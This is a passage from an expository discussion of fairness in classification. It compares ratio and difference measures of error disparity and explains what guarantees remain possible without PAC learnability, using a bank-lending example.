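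### Ratios and differences

Woodworth and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues needed much smaller samples. Than attributes this mainly to their use of differences between error rates instead of ratios, but they also limited the hypothesis class, which matters more here. In the construction with 2,000 cells, the memorising learner's error rates differ by about 0.34, so measuring the difference doesn't avoid the problem.

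Differences avoid the problem of small denominators. The gap between two error rates can't exceed the larger rate, which is at most the risk divided by that group's share of the population. If the risk is 0.01 and the smaller group is 20% of the population, the gap is at most 0.05. As the risk falls to zero, the gap does too, but the ratio can still take any value. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) also warns that ratio measures can grow without limit and lose their meaning.

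Than argues for ratios because they reflect proportional harm. Error rates of 0.50 and 0.51 differ by the same amount as 0.01 and 0.02, but in the second pair one group's error rate is twice the other's. The difference can also shrink while the ratio grows. If error rates fall from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.02, the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5.

However, a ratio depends on which outcome one counts. Error rates of 0.01 and 0.02 have a ratio of 2, but the corresponding accuracies, 99% and 98%, have a ratio of only 1.01. Than also appeals to the 80% rule, but this rule compares selection rates. In the original bank example, a perfect predictor approves 40% of one group and 60% of the other, so its selection ratio is 0.67 and it fails the rule.

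A fixed limit on the ratio of selection rates is no harder to handle than a limit on their difference. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that both kinds of measure are linear in the groups' selection rates. The 80% rule, for instance, requires the lower rate minus 0.8 times the higher one to be at least zero. A learner can estimate this quantity without dividing by a small number.

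### What remains possible without PAC learnability

When a class has infinite VC dimension, no learner meets the PAC guarantee, but a weaker guarantee may still be possible. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2025), in *A Fine-grained Characterization of PAC Learnability*, determine exactly which weaker guarantees are possible. They assume that the data are clean and that the class contains a perfect classifier, and they allow the learner to return a randomised classifier.

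Bressan and colleagues' main theorem covers any finite set of labels and any list of costs, each with a target that the learner must meet up to ε. The learner can meet all the targets if and only if, for every set J of labels, either random guessing meets the targets whenever the true labels all come from J, or there is a limit to how many points the class can label in every possible way using J. They call this limit the J-cube dimension. With two labels, it is the VC dimension.

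For a bank, let z₊ be the share of all applicants that it wrongly approves and z₋ the share that it wrongly refuses. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner can bring both as close to zero as it likes. If it is infinite, the learner can guarantee exactly the pairs with

√z₊ + √z₋ ≥ 1.

A learner can reach all of these pairs without using the features. It estimates the share q of applicants who would repay and approves each applicant with the same probability p. It wrongly approves a share p(1 − q) and wrongly refuses a share (1 − p)q. Some p keeps these shares within z₊ and z₋ respectively if z₊/(1 − q) + z₋/q ≥ 1. The left-hand side is lowest at q = √z₋/(√z₊ + √z₋), where it equals (√z₊ + √z₋)², so a suitable p exists for every q if √z₊ + √z₋ ≥ 1. If q or 1 − q is very small, a constant classifier meets the targets.

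For example, the bank can limit each kind of error to 25% of applicants. To limit wrong approvals to 4%, it must allow wrong refusals of up to 64%. Wrong refusals reach 64% when 80% of applicants would repay and the bank approves 20% at random.

No learner can do better, for much the same reason as in Than's proof. The class can label arbitrarily many points in every possible way, so the labels of unseen points may be independent of everything the learner has seen. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues showed in *Of Dice and Games* (2024) that any better guarantee could be turned into a nearly perfect one. For example, if a learner could limit both errors to 24% in every population labelled by the class, an algorithm could run it repeatedly on reweighted samples and combine the results into a nearly perfect classifier.

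With more than two labels, a class can be partly learnable. Suppose borrowers repay on time, repay late or default, and the class is simple enough for a learner to tell on-time repayment from default, but not late repayment from either. The learner can then make almost no mistakes about on-time repayers and defaulters, but in the worst case it must misclassify every late repayer to do so.

### A fairness front made of random decisions

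The costs in these theorems depend on the true and predicted labels, not on the group, so Bressan and colleagues don't describe a fairness front. One can derive such a front by applying their result to each group separately, if the classifier is allowed to use group membership.

If the VC dimension is infinite in both groups, the learner can guarantee nothing better than random approval. It can approve both groups at the same rate, which satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity perfectly, but it can't guarantee higher accuracy than the better constant classifier.

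Accuracy and fairness trade off when only one group is unlearnable. Suppose group 0 makes up 20% of applicants and 20% of its members would repay. The class has infinite VC dimension in this group. In group 1, half would repay and the VC dimension is finite, so with enough data the learner makes almost no mistakes there. If the learner approves a share p of group 0 at random, its risk is about 0.04 + 0.12p and its equal-opportunity disparity is about 1 − p.

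| Share of group 0 approved | Risk | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 |

The true front is the single point with zero risk and zero disparity, because the class contains a perfect classifier. The line in the table is the best a learner can guarantee. (Refusing repayers in group 1 would also reduce disparity, but would lose more than three times as much accuracy.) Under the weighted objective, refusing everyone in group 0 is better for λ below 0.12, and approving them all is better for higher λ.

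More examples from group 0 would not improve this guarantee. The bank would need a smaller class, which means assuming something about how repayment in group 0 depends on the features. Than instead recommends a richer class for groups that the current class can't fit. This helps when the bank moves from cutoffs to intervals, which raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2. But a class rich enough to fit any labelling leaves the learner with random decisions.
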